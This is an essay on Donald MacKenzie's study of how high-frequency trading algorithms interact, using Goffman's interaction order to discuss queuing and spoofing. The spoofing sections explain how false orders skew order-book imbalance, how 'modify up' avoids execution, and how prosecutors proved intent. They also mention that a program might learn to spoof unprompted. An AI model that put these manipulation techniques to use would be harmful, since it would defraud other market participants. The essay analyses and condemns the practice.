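# Donald MacKenzie on how trading algorithms interact

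## Goffman's idea and the electronic order book

Donald MacKenzie, Professor of Sociology at the University of Edinburgh since 1992, studies how technical systems come to take the form they do. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists books on nuclear missile guidance (*Inventing Accuracy*, 1990), financial models (*An Engine, not a Camera*, 2006) and very fast automated trading (*Trading at the Speed of Light*, 2021). In *How Algorithms Interact* (2019), MacKenzie asks whether ideas that the sociologist Erving Goffman developed by watching people meet face to face can also describe computer programs that trade with one another.

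The question arose because programs had taken over so much of the work of trading. Until the mid-1990s, nearly every trade in US shares needed a person on a telephone or a trading floor. By 2018, as MacKenzie (2018) reported in *Material Signals*, most of that trading took place in five data centres in New Jersey. Around half of purchases and sales of US shares came from high-frequency trading (HFT), in which a firm trades automatically and extremely fast for its own profit, making very large numbers of small transactions.

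The freely available manuscript of *How Algorithms Interact*, dated April 2016, draws on 185 interviews, most of them in Chicago and New York, with people who write trading programs, traders who use them, exchange staff, technology suppliers and regulators. The abstract of the version published in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2019 gives the number as 338. In the manuscript, MacKenzie also describes attending two industry meetings, visiting a data centre, and reading trade press, online forums and regulators' enforcement actions.

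### From the face-to-face encounter to the trading screen

Goffman became known for describing how people behave in company, such as where they stand, when they glance at each other, and how they handle a blush. He wrote "The Interaction Order" as his 1982 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, but was too ill with cancer to deliver it and died before it was published in 1983. He used the title phrase for the domain of conduct among people who are "physically in one another's response presence", meaning close enough to notice and respond to what the others do.

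Goffman thought the interaction order deserved study of its own because it has its own logic and processes, which a sociologist cannot simply infer from class, wealth or law. In his view, those things do shape what happens when people meet, but only through what he called "loose coupling". The queue was one of his examples. First come, first served decides who goes next, and while that rule holds, people's rank outside the queue makes no difference. Treating the interaction order as a separate subject also had a practical use, he added, because it would let sociologists compare societies with each other, and their own society with its past.

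Bodily presence was the awkward part of the definition, as Goffman half conceded when he allowed, in a parenthesis, that the telephone and the mails might offer "reduced versions of the primordial real thing". The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina went further after studying foreign-exchange dealers in different banks who traded through a Reuters system. The system carried requests for prices along with typed messages, including the odd "please" and "thanks". The dealers could identify one another, and each owed the others a prompt answer. Knorr Cetina therefore redefined response presence in terms of time, so that a person is present if they are accountable "for responding without inappropriate delay".

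In *The Synthetic Situation*, Knorr Cetina (2009) used the term "synthetic situations" for encounters that include electronic projections on a screen, and argued that such a situation can itself become an "other" with whom participants deal. A trader in a fully anonymous electronic market deals only with the market as the screen presents it, and has no colleague at another bank to answer.

Alex Preda, another sociologist of finance, studied people in that position, many of them trading alone. In *Brief Encounters. Calculation and the Interaction Order of Anonymous Electronic Markets* (2008), Preda used Goffman's concepts to argue that traders form their calculations in something like a game against strangers, whom they make present by reading the screen, rather than taking them ready-made from a plan. Some of the traders spoke aloud to these strangers as "guys" or "dudes", though nobody could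 hear. *Tags, transaction types and communication in online anonymous markets* (2013) described how traders also chat with one another to sort anonymous transactions into types by their visible features. A trader might decide that an order came from an individual, an institution or a robot.

In a talk to the American Sociological Association in 2013, Knorr Cetina used the phrase "the interaction order of algorithms", and MacKenzie set out to see what it could mean if taken literally, as interaction between programs. He uses "algorithm" as his interviewees do. For people who build trading systems, the word means a program running on a physical machine, which takes time to act, gives off heat and sits in a particular place, whereas in computer science it usually means an abstract procedure, a finite set of exact instructions. The interaction order of algorithms is then all the effects that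 such programs have on each other.

This definition is much looser than anything in Goffman or Knorr Cetina. It would also cover two thermostats in one room, which affect each other but need no sociological explanation. Knorr Cetina's version of response presence also had a moral side, since a dealer who ignores a request has let somebody down, whereas a program that drops a message has only malfunctioned. The definition is therefore not enough to support the argument, which has to rest on what the algorithms do. MacKenzie bases it mainly on two kinds of conduct, queuing and "spoofing" (placing bids or offers that one intends to cancel before they trade).

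### How the algorithms meet

Trading algorithms interact mainly through an exchange's computers and seldom send anything to each other directly. Many of the servers involved, perhaps most, are in no more than fifteen data centres worldwide. One is Cermak in Chicago, a former printworks that produced the Sears Roebuck catalogue. Trading firms put their servers in these buildings to be as close as possible to the exchange's computers.

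An algorithm acts by having its server's network card send a message that makes a new bid to buy or offer to sell, or that changes or cancels an earlier order. The message travels through a cable, typically about 100 metres long, to the exchange's matching engine, the program that executes trades. If a new order results in a bid and an offer for the same thing at the same price, the engine executes a trade. Otherwise, it adds the order to the order book, the exchange's electronic list of bids and offers not yet executed or cancelled. It also passes the details, without names, to a feed server, which sends them to every firm that subscribes to the exchange's data feed.

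Each subscriber's server then uses the stream of messages to build and update its own copy of the book. The firm's algorithms make their calculations from this copy and may send another message to the matching engine, which changes the book again and sets off another round of updates. MacKenzie says that algorithms "observe" the order book, and notes that the word is his, not his interviewees'. The algorithms also help to make the book they observe, since their own orders are part of it.

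All this happens so fast that the length of the cable matters. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so 100 metres of cable adds half a microsecond each way. One interviewee told MacKenzie in October 2016 that an HFT algorithm had to respond to the simpler kinds of signal in under a microsecond. In December 2011 the same person had thought five microseconds was fast enough.

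The order book gives every algorithm a view of the whole market in a given share, which has few parallels in face-to-face life. At a party, most guests attend to the few people near them, and perhaps only an anxious host watches the entire room. Trading algorithms respond to a common picture of everything on display. For this reason MacKenzie, who credits the point to Yuval Millo, warns that the "swarm" metaphor, which writers on automated systems often use, needs care here. In a swarm, order emerges because each member responds to its nearest neighbours, as birds in a flock do.

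This general pattern has exceptions. Exchanges accept certain hidden orders that the data feed leaves out, and a firm sometimes receives confirmation of its own trade before the feed reports it. Some effects are local to a firm, whose software may stop one of its algorithms from buying what another is selling, or bar all of them from adding to a position that one has already made large. Some trading venues, especially for bonds and foreign exchange, have no central order book at all. Talk of swarms would fit these exceptions best.

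### Reading and trading against a book

MacKenzie invents an order book for a single share to show what information is available to an algorithm. Individual offers appear below in order of arrival.

| Price | Shares bid for, total | Shares offered, by order | Shares offered, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.04 | | 100, 200, 100, 700 | 1,100 |
| $45.03 | | 50, 400 | 450 |
| $45.02 | | 40, 300, 1,000 | 1,340 |
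| $45.01 | | 50, 50, 200, 100 | 400 |
| $45.00 | | 100, 50, 200, 600 | 950 |
| $44.99 | 344 | | |
| $44.98 | 350 | | |
| $44.97 | 330 | | |
| $44.96 | 100 | | |
| $44.95 | 200 | | |

The best offer is $45.00 and the best bid $44.99, so nothing trades until somebody sends a new order. Sellers are offering 4,240 shares and buyers are bidding for 1,324, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. The simplest reading of this order-book imbalance is that the price is about to fall.

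MacKenzie says no sophisticated algorithm would rely on such a crude count. His interviewees described weighted averages, in which orders near the best price matter more, and ways of tracking how the book changes over time. In one of his illustrations, the weight is 1 at the best price, a half at the next price and a quarter at the one after. If the weights keep halving to the edge of this book, the weighted offers total 1,610 and the weighted bids 626.5. The ratio drops to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a sign that the price will fall.

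An algorithm can profit from such a forecast by "taking liquidity", which means trading at once against orders already in the book. Suppose it sends an order to sell 344 shares at $44.99. The matching engine pairs this with the waiting bids, and the sale empties that level of the book. If the order had been for 500 shares, the remaining 156 would have stayed in the book as a new best offer. The firm gains if it can later buy the shares back for less than $44.99. If it does so by taking liquidity again, the best offer must fall two cents, from $45.00 to $44.98, before the firm makes one cent a share, ignoring fees.

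A market-making algorithm earns the gap between bid and offer that the taker pays. It keeps both a bid and a higher offer in the book and waits for others to trade against them. Suppose it bids for 100 shares at $44.99 and offers 100 at $45.00. If both orders trade, the firm buys for $4,499 and sells for $4,500, making one dollar. HFT firms repeat this an enormous number of times. The danger is that the price moves when only one of the orders has traded. If the bid trades and the price then drops to $44.90, the firm holds shares worth nine dollars less than it paid, and needs nine successful rounds to recover the loss.

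Makers therefore need forecasts as much as takers do, and the two kinds of algorithm are often in a race that nanoseconds (billionths of a second) can decide. In "The War among Algorithms", a 2021 piece for Berfrois, MacKenzie describes how, when prices move, market-making algorithms try to cancel their out-of-date bids and offers before taking algorithms can trade against them.

The other large group consists of execution algorithms, which trade on behalf of institutions such as investment funds. They split a big "parent" order, perhaps for a million shares, into "child" orders of as few as 100, so that other traders do not notice it and move their prices. Execution algorithms may take or make liquidity, but they differ from other trading algorithms because they carry out a decision to buy or sell that somebody has already made.

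### Programs without selves

MacKenzie himself raises the obvious objection that none of this resembles what Goffman studied. Algorithms have "silicon bodies" and interact instrumentally, whereas people are subtle and expressive. As far as anyone knows, algorithms also lack the self-consciousness that people often find painful. A program has no face to lose, so it cannot feel the embarrassment that matters a great deal in Goffman's work.

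MacKenzie replies by pointing to the human traders whom Knorr Cetina and Preda studied. In most anonymous electronic markets, a person at a screen often has the same information as an algorithm (the order book) and the same few options, which are to enter an order, cancel it or sometimes modify it. The person uses a mouse and keyboard, while the algorithm uses a direct connection. He argues that if Goffman's concept helped to explain human trading, one should not rule it out in advance for algorithmic trading.

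The reply is fair, but it shows only that people and programs use the same channel. Preda's lone traders also did a good deal outside the channel. They imagined opponents, talked to them and put on displays for themselves, which is partly why Goffman was useful for describing them. The information is also not quite the same for people and programs when timing is considered, because a person cannot act on a book that changes within microseconds. However, MacKenzie claims less than the objection supposes. He asks the reader to suspend intuitive judgement while he tries the idea out, and says plainly that people and algorithms are different kinds of being. People, not algorithms, get angry about queue-jumping and are charged with spoofing.

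MacKenzie's claim is about responsibility for the outcome. One can reasonably regard a single trading algorithm as the delegate of the person or firm that runs it, but he writes that "the ensemble of interacting algorithms is not our individual or collective delegate". Interaction may change what a program does even when its code stays the same.

A crude algorithm, for example, might have one rule, to sell whenever offers outnumber bids by three to one. Given MacKenzie's invented order book, it would sell. Without the single offer of 1,000 shares at $45.02, the ratio would fall to about 2.4 to 1 and the algorithm would do nothing. A stranger's order, which may never trade, therefore determines what the algorithm does on the firm's behalf. If several firms run similar rules, their algorithms may all sell together and push the price down, though no firm decided that it should fall.

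Crowds of human sellers also cause unwanted price falls, so this part of the claim is not unique to machines. But a person who joins a panic can say something about why. A firm whose algorithm joins one has to work out the reason afterwards, and its own code will not be enough. The explanation also depends partly on the orders sent by other firms' algorithms, which are hard to make out in the records.

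## What interviews show about queues and deception

Market data rarely show which firm sent an order, so MacKenzie relied mainly on interviews with people who build, run, supply or regulate the algorithms. There is no list of high-frequency traders from which to draw a random sample. MacKenzie explains in *Material Signals* that he began with traders he had met at industry meetings or read about in the trade press, and they led him to others. That study uses interviews with 194 people, including 54 founders and current or former employees of high-frequency trading firms, 54 members and staff of exchanges and other trading venues, 18 suppliers of technology and communication links, and eight regulators.

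MacKenzie interviewed traders without a fixed list of questions. Firms guard their methods, and he did not press for the details of what traders call "secret sauce". He asked about common practices, then compared the answers with suppliers' accounts and economists' research. In October 2011, for example, one trader hinted that some firms did not wait for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) to report what was trading. He refused to explain, saying that he might lose his legs as well as his job. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the matter in 2013, the trader explained that he had meant the early confirmations firms received of their own trades. The hint was accurate, but MacKenzie could not have used it on its own.

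### A place in the queue

Most matching engines execute orders at the same price in order of arrival. In MacKenzie's invented order book, four offers stand at $45.00, for 100, 50, 200 and 600 shares. The last offer cannot trade until buyers take the 350 shares ahead of it or sellers withdraw them.

A liquidity-taking algorithm seldom has to wait like this, but a market-making algorithm earns nothing until its orders trade, and an order too far back in the queue may never trade. MacKenzie, in *The War Among Algorithms*, adds that the back of the queue is dangerous. In the example, a small buyer takes the first offer or two, and the price doesn't move. The owner of the 600-share offer sells mainly when buyers want a lot of shares, which is also when the price is most likely to rise. That owner may then have sold shares for $45.00 that cost $45.01 a moment later.

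Older interviewees told MacKenzie that traders on Chicago's trading floors often agreed about who had been first to shout or signal a price, and by convention that person deserved the first trade. Favours and habits of sharing also affected who got to trade. A matching engine enforces the order of arrival whether or not anyone agrees with it, and no algorithm can jump the queue, so firms compete to join it faster.

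Trading firms write software that wastes as little computer time as possible ("close-to-the-metal" programming). Their servers stand near the exchange's, and for most trading of US shares and futures, coiled cables give every firm a connection of the same length. Even so, MacKenzie reports that a firm can pay around $20,000 a month for a connection with more bandwidth or fewer switches. One interviewee's firm had measured an average difference of three microseconds between the standard and fastest connections to one exchange, which is a long time for an algorithm that has to respond in under one microsecond.

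Orders also pass through gateways, servers that process them before they reach the matching engine. Several firms often share a gateway, and if one of them sends very large numbers of orders, it can delay the others' orders. A former high-frequency trader told MacKenzie that when this happened, it helped to know exactly whom to call at the exchange instead of starting at "some low-level help-centre desk".

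Goffman's point that rank doesn't affect a person's place in a queue applies here only to orders that have already arrived. Money and knowing whom to phone both affect when an order arrives. The comparison with human queues still holds, because people who are free in the morning also tend to get to the front of those.

### Special orders and privileged traders

The angriest disputes about queuing concern US shares, because some algorithms can use special types of order to get ahead in the queue. These orders grew out of Regulation NMS (National Market System), a set of federal rules first implemented in 2007. The rules require a matching engine to check the best bid and best offer on every other US exchange before it adds an order that other traders will see. If another exchange has a bid at $45.00, the engine may not add an offer at $45.00 to its own book and must send that offer to the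 other exchange to trade. Incoming orders often wait while the engine makes these checks.

An Intermarket Sweep Order avoids the wait. It carries an electronic flag that the sender uses to declare that it has also sent orders to trade against any quotes on other exchanges that would otherwise block the order. Only registered broker-dealers, and customers they authorise, may use the flag.

Regulation NMS restricts the entry of displayed orders but not hidden ones. "Hide Not Slide", which the exchange Direct Edge launched in 2009, takes advantage of this difference. A hidden order normally stands behind displayed orders at the same price, but when the rules keep the displayed orders out of the book, an order that starts out hidden can reach the head of the queue.

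According to MacKenzie, critics of the Intermarket Sweep Order and Hide Not Slide are in effect complaining that both let social status back into the queue. The complaint fits the Intermarket Sweep Order better, because a firm's right to use the flag depends on its legal standing or its broker. Hide Not Slide is easier to defend, since the hidden order may really have arrived first. Its critics can answer that the firms behind it in the queue had to wait because they had sent their orders openly.

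Moral language about queues also appears in exchange rules. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), guidance for the company's futures exchanges, forbids firms from sending the first part of an order message before they have a reason to trade and then completing it when a signal arrives. It calls the resulting advantage in speed or queue position "artificial" and "inequitable". But it allows traders to enter orders at many prices to gain queue position and cancel them as the market changes, unless something else suggests they meant to mislead or disrupt.

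MacKenzie uses Regulation NMS to illustrate Goffman's "loose coupling" between an interaction and the society around it. In the late 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, wanted more competition with the New York Stock Exchange. Prominent economists favoured a single national order book. The New York exchange and most of the smaller ones saw this as a threat to their existence and won support for a network linking separate exchanges. A single book would have had one queue at each price and no other exchanges to check, so neither special order would have had a purpose.

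Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) note in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* that European rules of 2007 also spread trading over several venues but included no equivalent mechanism for sending orders to the best price. Firms had to find their own ways of comparing prices.

In foreign exchange, the pressure came from large banks, whose trading systems were often slow and lost money to HFT firms' liquidity-taking algorithms. According to MacKenzie's 2016 manuscript, banks demanded, and often got, a privilege called "last look", which gave their market-making algorithms a short time, sometimes as long as a second, to decide whether a trade could go ahead. Interviewees said that HFT firms in foreign exchange had moved wholesale from taking liquidity to making it, though MacKenzie offers no trading data to show the size of the change.

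Other venues have protected market makers with "speed bumps", which delay taking algorithms by about three milliseconds so that makers can cancel out-of-date prices. MacKenzie noted in 2021 that regulators often regard these as unfair to takers. Last look goes further by letting a bank refuse a trade after somebody has accepted its price.

### How a false order works

The order book is useful for forecasting only if the orders in it are sincere. One can express its balance as a single number:

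imbalance = (B − O) / (B + O)

B is the number of shares bid for and O is the number offered. The result is +1 if the book holds only bids and −1 if it holds only offers. MacKenzie's example, with 1,324 shares bid for and 4,240 offered, gives −0.52. Halving the weight given to shares at each step away from the best price changes the result to −0.44. The first three weights are MacKenzie's, but the later weights, the formula and the calculations are not.

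Four large offers produce most of this imbalance. Three of them, for 1,000, 400 and 700 shares, are at least two price levels from the best offer. The fourth is the offer of 600 shares at $45.00.

| Offers left out of the count | Imbalance, unweighted | Imbalance, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| The three distant offers | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| The 600-share offer at $45.00 | −0.47 | −0.23 |
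| All four | −0.08 | −0.03 |

If all four large offers are false, the book is nearly balanced and gives little reason to expect the price to fall. A spoofer could have entered them to make other algorithms forecast a fall and sell. The spoofer would then buy at the lower price, cancel the offers and sell when the price recovers.

MacKenzie explains in *Material Signals* that such a trick can work because HFT algorithms respond predictably. They rely on the same few kinds of signal, usually combined in what amounts to a simple regression equation that forecasts the near-term price. The contents of the order book are the easiest of these signals to alter.

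Spoofers have usually kept their orders away from the best price, to leave time to cancel before anyone trades with them. In one complaint, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2015) alleged that a program moved large sell orders with the market to keep them at least three or four price levels from the best offer. Giving less weight to distant orders offers some protection against this, and interviewees told MacKenzie that this was partly why their algorithms did so. In the example, the three distant offers come to 2,100 shares but add only 343.75 to the weighted total, while the single offer at $45.00 adds its full 600. Weighting therefore increases the reward for a spoofer who is willing to risk an order at the best price.

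One interviewee had programmed his firm's algorithms to give a single large order less weight than several small ones of the same total size, because the large one was less likely to be real. A spoofer can get around this by splitting the false order into smaller ones. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2023) describes charges against a trader who allegedly used either one large order or several that added up to a large quantity. MacKenzie suggests that an algorithm can split an order more easily than a person can, because it can quickly enter many small orders of random sizes.

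As of 2016, the same interviewee and one other were trying out support vector machines, a machine-learning method that sorts cases into classes, to separate real orders from false ones. MacKenzie was surprised to find little other use of artificial intelligence in predicting prices. Market-making algorithms needed very fast and therefore simple calculations. Taking algorithms could be slower and more sophisticated, but the patterns they looked for were often hard to learn because they were barely distinguishable from noise.

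Another interviewee described orders that a firm placed to find out whether other orders were real. The firm still intended to cancel its own orders, but it gained information instead of an immediate profit.

None of MacKenzie's interviewees admitted to writing a program that spoofed, so his evidence about spoofing comes from people who were guarding against it. They could describe their own defences at first hand, but had to infer who or what was spoofing them, and it could have been a person rather than another algorithm. The sociologist Jakob Arnoldi used three cases to show that people also try to mislead algorithms into making mistakes, according to a summary in Theory, Culture & Society's *Jakob Arnoldi on High Frequency Trading*.

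### An order that gave up its place

In June 2015, an interviewee told MacKenzie about a pattern of orders for futures on the CME's electronic system. The orders were at the best price, where a false order has most influence and is most likely to trade by accident. Somebody was using an instruction called "modify up", which increases the size of an existing order and sends it to the back of the queue. "You should never do that in a FIFO market," the interviewee said, using the abbreviation for "first in, first out". (A minority of markets share out trades in proportion to the size of orders, and there the instruction does no harm.)

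Losing an order's place in the queue helps a spoofer. In the example book, the 600-share offer has 350 shares in front of it, so small purchases will not reach it. As those shares trade and new offers arrive behind it, the order moves forward and the risk that it will be filled grows. Increasing the order's size again returns it to the back and makes the supply look larger.

The interviewee's firm considered the behaviour "weird" and took it as evidence of spoofing, though incompetence could also have explained it. The interviewee attributed the orders to a mainstream HFT business, whereas earlier allegations had involved individuals or marginal firms. When MacKenzie wrote the manuscript, there had been no official ruling.

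The reasoning behind the suspicion is sound, but it does not settle what happened in 2015. CME Group's rule forbids entering an order with intent to modify it to avoid execution, and the exchange's investigators may consider an order's queue position when they look for a violation.

MacKenzie presents the episode as a breach of the normal interaction order of queuing, which the firm noticed much as people notice someone behaving oddly in a line. A simpler explanation is that a place near the front is worth money, so anyone who keeps giving it up probably has a reason. The firm could infer this just by assuming that traders want to profit, without any norm shared among algorithms. The people at the firm noticed the oddity, and MacKenzie does not say that an algorithm did.

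CME Group also prohibits a practice that uses queuing more directly. A firm sends an order to buy more shares or contracts than are on offer at the best price. The unfilled part of the order becomes the first bid at that price, and other traders queue behind it. The firm then sends a large order to sell at the same price. Software that prevents the firm from trading with itself cancels its bid, so it sells to the traders who queued behind it. They lose because they queued in the ordinary way. The exchange does not say how often this happens.

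### Concealment that traders accept

Goffman thought some concealment was acceptable, such as a medical student hiding nervousness from a patient. Execution algorithms conceal the size of an institution's order, which is also openly accepted as worth hiding. The head of a large business that supplied these algorithms told MacKenzie that his job was to ensure "no-one can work out what the hell's going on".

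Algorithms that split a large order into small ones vary the size and timing of the small orders to disguise them, but this does not always work because they must finish the large order within a limited time. One high-frequency trader quoted in *Material Signals* calls them "extremely predictable" as a result. MacKenzie adds that more accurate clocks and steadier exchange computers have made it possible, though still very difficult, to recognise the same HFT algorithm from its repeated responses, despite the anonymous order book.

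Critics of HFT usually treat the algorithms that hide large orders as good and those that hunt for them as bad. One interviewee, impatient with this view, asked why somebody who hides an imbalance between supply and demand should be a better person than somebody who tries to discover it.

His question about hiding and detecting is a good one, but it does not excuse spoofing. An execution algorithm hides the total order size, but each small order it sends is a real offer to trade. A spoofer presents an order as real while intending to cancel it. CME Group makes a similar distinction. It permits iceberg orders, which show only part of their size, but does not let a trader hide a large bid in one and then enter misleading offers to push the price down to it.

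### What the builders know

An HFT interviewee warned MacKenzie that people could describe their algorithms "in all honesty" and still be wrong because "they're just not measuring it right". Promising anonymity or gaining someone's trust does not remove this kind of error.

Ann-Christina Lange, a sociologist at Copenhagen Business School, watched traders in five HFT firms for periods of a few hours to six weeks and conducted 82 interviews. In *Organizational Ignorance* (2016), she describes traders who often answered her questions with "That I don't know". At first she suspected that they were keeping secrets, but a lawyer who worked for the industry explained that they might really not know.

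The fastest firms often deliberately limited what their own staff knew about their systems, because their strategies were short enough to steal easily. A developer might write one part of a system without seeing the rest, which one trader compared to doing a jigsaw without the picture. A partner at a firm that supplied the industry said that in some cases even the head of trading did not know what an algorithm was doing.

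Lange's findings make MacKenzie's problem worse, since an interviewee may have seen only a fragment of the algorithm. They also support what he says about queues. The traders she met cared a lot about being near the front of the queue, and she concluded that HFT had more to do with placing orders than with forecasting prices. MacKenzie gives forecasting more importance than she does, but if many firms use the same simple signals, speed and queue position may decide who profits from them. Economists have also found separate support for his claim that HFT algorithms use order-book imbalance: the imbalance helps to predict prices, and HFT firms trade in ways consistent with using it.

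Deception is harder to establish by watching traders. One told Lange that he could "in no way" see the intention behind a pattern in the order book. Robert Seyfert, whose *Automation and Affect* also draws on fieldwork in algorithmic and high-frequency trading companies, found that people in the markets disagreed about irregular patterns. One person might see manipulation where another saw predatory trading or a mistake. As Lange and colleagues summarise his argument, they disagreed partly because they lacked information and partly because people in different positions had different tools and suspicions.

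*On studying algorithms ethnographically* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2018) calls algorithms "objects of ignorance" that pose problems for both practitioners and ethnographers. In the "modify up" case, an observer at the interviewee's firm could have learned in detail why its staff suspected spoofing, but finding out what the orders were for would require evidence from the firm that sent them.

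## What court records and market data show

Prosecutors can search a suspect's emails, notes and software, and so obtain the evidence that MacKenzie's interviewee lacked in the "modify up" case. Their cases confirm that people have used programs to mislead other traders. Until 2014, though, no American trader had faced criminal charges for spoofing.

### From admired skill to crime

Spoofing was harder on Chicago's crowded trading floors, but traders who managed it went unpunished. One former floor trader told MacKenzie that people saw it as similar to a bluff in poker, and that "it was in some ways admired". MacKenzie (2015), in *Spoofing*, an article for the London Review of Books, adds that the same traders were strict about honouring deals. If somebody went back on a deal even once, everyone else might refuse to trade with them again.

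This tolerance lasted into the early years of electronic trading. An exchange's head of surveillance told Arnoldi that five years earlier, people would have blamed the victims for programming "stupid algos".

Section 747 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act outlawed spoofing by name and defined it by the trader's intent to cancel the order. According to MacKenzie, it also made the legal tests for criminal prosecution less strict. Even so, for the next few years spoofers faced only administrative action, and they could treat the fines as a business expense.

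Michael Coscia, who ran the futures firm Panther Energy Trading, was the first to face criminal charges for spoofing. IR Impact's *First HFT conviction for spoofing* (2015) reports that he had already paid $2.8 million and accepted a one-year trading ban in a civil case in 2013. In October 2014, a federal grand jury in Illinois indicted him on six counts of commodities fraud and six of spoofing. A jury convicted him in November 2015 after deliberating for one hour, and in July 2016 he received a three-year prison sentence. Hersch's *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof* defends the sentence on ethical grounds.

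British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from west London, in April 2015. The US Department of Justice quoted emails in which he had allegedly asked for help adding "a cancel if close function" to his trading software. He wanted to vary how close the market could get before the program withdrew an order. In MacKenzie's invented order book, such a program might offer shares at $45.02 and cancel the offer as soon as the best offer rose to $45.01, whereas a genuine seller at $45.02 would be pleased to see the price approach.

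Sarao denied wrongdoing and fought extradition, but he pleaded guilty in 2016. In January 2020, a Chicago judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. He and Coscia had both used programs to enter and quickly cancel orders, as farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, noted after Coscia's conviction. The two cases are good evidence that algorithms take part in deception, at least when a person sets them up to do so.

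Coscia's indictment may have quickly changed how other traders behaved. In 2014, a Chicago trader told MacKenzie that most new orders in the futures market were fake, but that their firm's algorithms had detected far less spoofing in the three weeks since the indictment. The same trader described orders used to test whether other orders are real, and said these were replacing the old kind.

A count by one firm over three weeks is weak evidence. The firm's algorithms could detect only the patterns they were programmed to find, so the count would also fall if spoofers changed their methods, and the trader's second remark suggests that some had. October 2014 was also an unusual month, with a violent swing in the Treasury market that regulators spent months investigating. The observation fits MacKenzie's claim that law and other outside forces shape how algorithms interact, but measuring the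 effect would take records from many firms over a much longer period.

MacKenzie (2022), in a journal article also titled *Spoofing*, argues that criminal law drew a particularly strong boundary between spoofing and legitimate trading. Once a trader had gone to prison, ambivalence about spoofing among people in the markets and inconsistent punishment by the authorities were no longer tenable. MacKenzie adds that the boundary is not yet fully drawn.

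Later prosecutions support both parts of this argument. The Department of Justice charged only four people with spoofing in futures from 2011 to 2017, then 16 in 2018 and 2019, according to Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law*. But in April 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron of conspiring to commit commodity fraud by spoofing. *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018) compares his case with Coscia's.

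### Proving what a trader intended

The legal test depends on intent because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Market makers, for example, cancel theirs when prices move. Hersch cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that, for exchange-traded products, the volume traded averaged about 0.2% of the volume ordered.

Whether an order counts as spoofing depends on what the trader intended when entering it. Vega Economics' *Spoofing Enforcement in an Increasingly Complex World* quotes CFTC guidance that spoofing requires intent "beyond recklessness" and that cancelling an order in good faith is legal. A trader who enters a large order, changes their mind and withdraws it is not spoofing, even if the order moved the price.

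A program has no intent of its own that a court could examine, so prosecutors have to look for evidence of a person's intent. The phrase "cancel if close" was useful to them because Sarao had allegedly described the plan in an email before the program carried it out. If a program learned to spoof without instructions, there would be no such email to use as evidence.

Asking a trader afterwards is less reliable, partly because a manipulator may lie. Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) notes that investigators may struggle to identify who originated an order, and that someone who places thousands of orders a day may not remember a particular one.

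The case of Mingran Wang, a fund manager who pleaded guilty to securities fraud in June 2026, is much better documented. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026) describes more than 3,000 alleged instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024, which brought in about $1.3 million. Wang allegedly placed false orders through one brokerage and real ones through another, often in his wife's name. Investigators said they found notes on his computer with advice to hide, randomise his pattern and claim he had never heard of spoofing.

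### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Wang's case was criminal, but several other recent cases ended in civil penalties. In September 2025, the CFTC fined the Colorado trader Brett Falloon and his firm $200,000 and banned him from trading for 12 months. Banares (2025) reported in *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* that the agency alleged his false orders totaled five times as many contracts as his real ones.

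In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois imposed penalties and trading bans on precious metals traders, according to BrokersView's *CFTC Announces Enforcement Updates*. The orders ended a case the CFTC brought in September 2019 against Michael Nowak and Gregg Smith, formerly of JPMorgan.

Sidney Lebental, who had run a trading desk at a global bank in New York, agreed in May 2026 to pay $200,000 and stop trading for a month. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) notes that he neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The allegations covered about 50 occasions in 2019. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), Lebental allegedly placed false orders mainly in one kind of Treasury bond future to trade at better prices in other futures and in the bonds themselves, so the full alleged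 scheme would not have been visible in any single order book.

Spoofing is still illegal and people still get caught, but a $200,000 settlement seven years after the event is a much lighter penalty than Coscia's prison sentence. *Classified Intel, Crypto and a Special Forces Sergeant*, a 2026 note by the law firm Katten, says that the CFTC had brought new enforcement actions more slowly over the previous fiscal year. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reported that in October 2026 the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, spoke about using artificial intelligence to police markets and about whether the rules adopted after the 2008 crisis had gone "too far".

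### Whether spoofing is like bluffing

Some academics agree with the floor traders' comparison to poker. In *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading* (2016), Ricky Cooper, Michael Davis and Ben Van Vliet accept that deception is usually wrong, but argue that society should treat many deceptive trading practices as it treats bluffing. In their view, traders know that others deceive and consent to it by entering the market, and deception pushes firms to build algorithms that are harder to fool. They also argue that if spoofing is wrong, splitting up a large order to disguise it must be wrong too, which they consider absurd.

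Hersch answers that people can know about a practice without agreeing to it. Someone who moves to a high-crime neighbourhood because they can't afford anywhere else near work hasn't consented to being a victim. Hacking and burglary also encourage better defences, but that doesn't excuse them. As for splitting orders, Hersch argues that the full size of an order is the trader's private information, whereas the displayed bids and offers are public and a spoofer has no right to distort them.

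Hersch's main argument is that spoofing interferes with the purpose of futures markets. A business that expects to buy or sell a commodity can use futures to fix the price in advance and so reduce its risk. It can do this quickly only if speculators are ready to take the other side. Spoofing makes the order book less trustworthy, which makes it harder for speculators to do so, and the business has to carry its risk for longer. A bluff in poker does no similar damage because poker has no comparable use.

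The argument depends on the empirical claim that spoofing noticeably harms the market, but Hersch does not measure this harm. Some evidence supports the claim. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, cite work on futures by Y. Wang (2015), who found that spoofing was profitable and destabilised the market.

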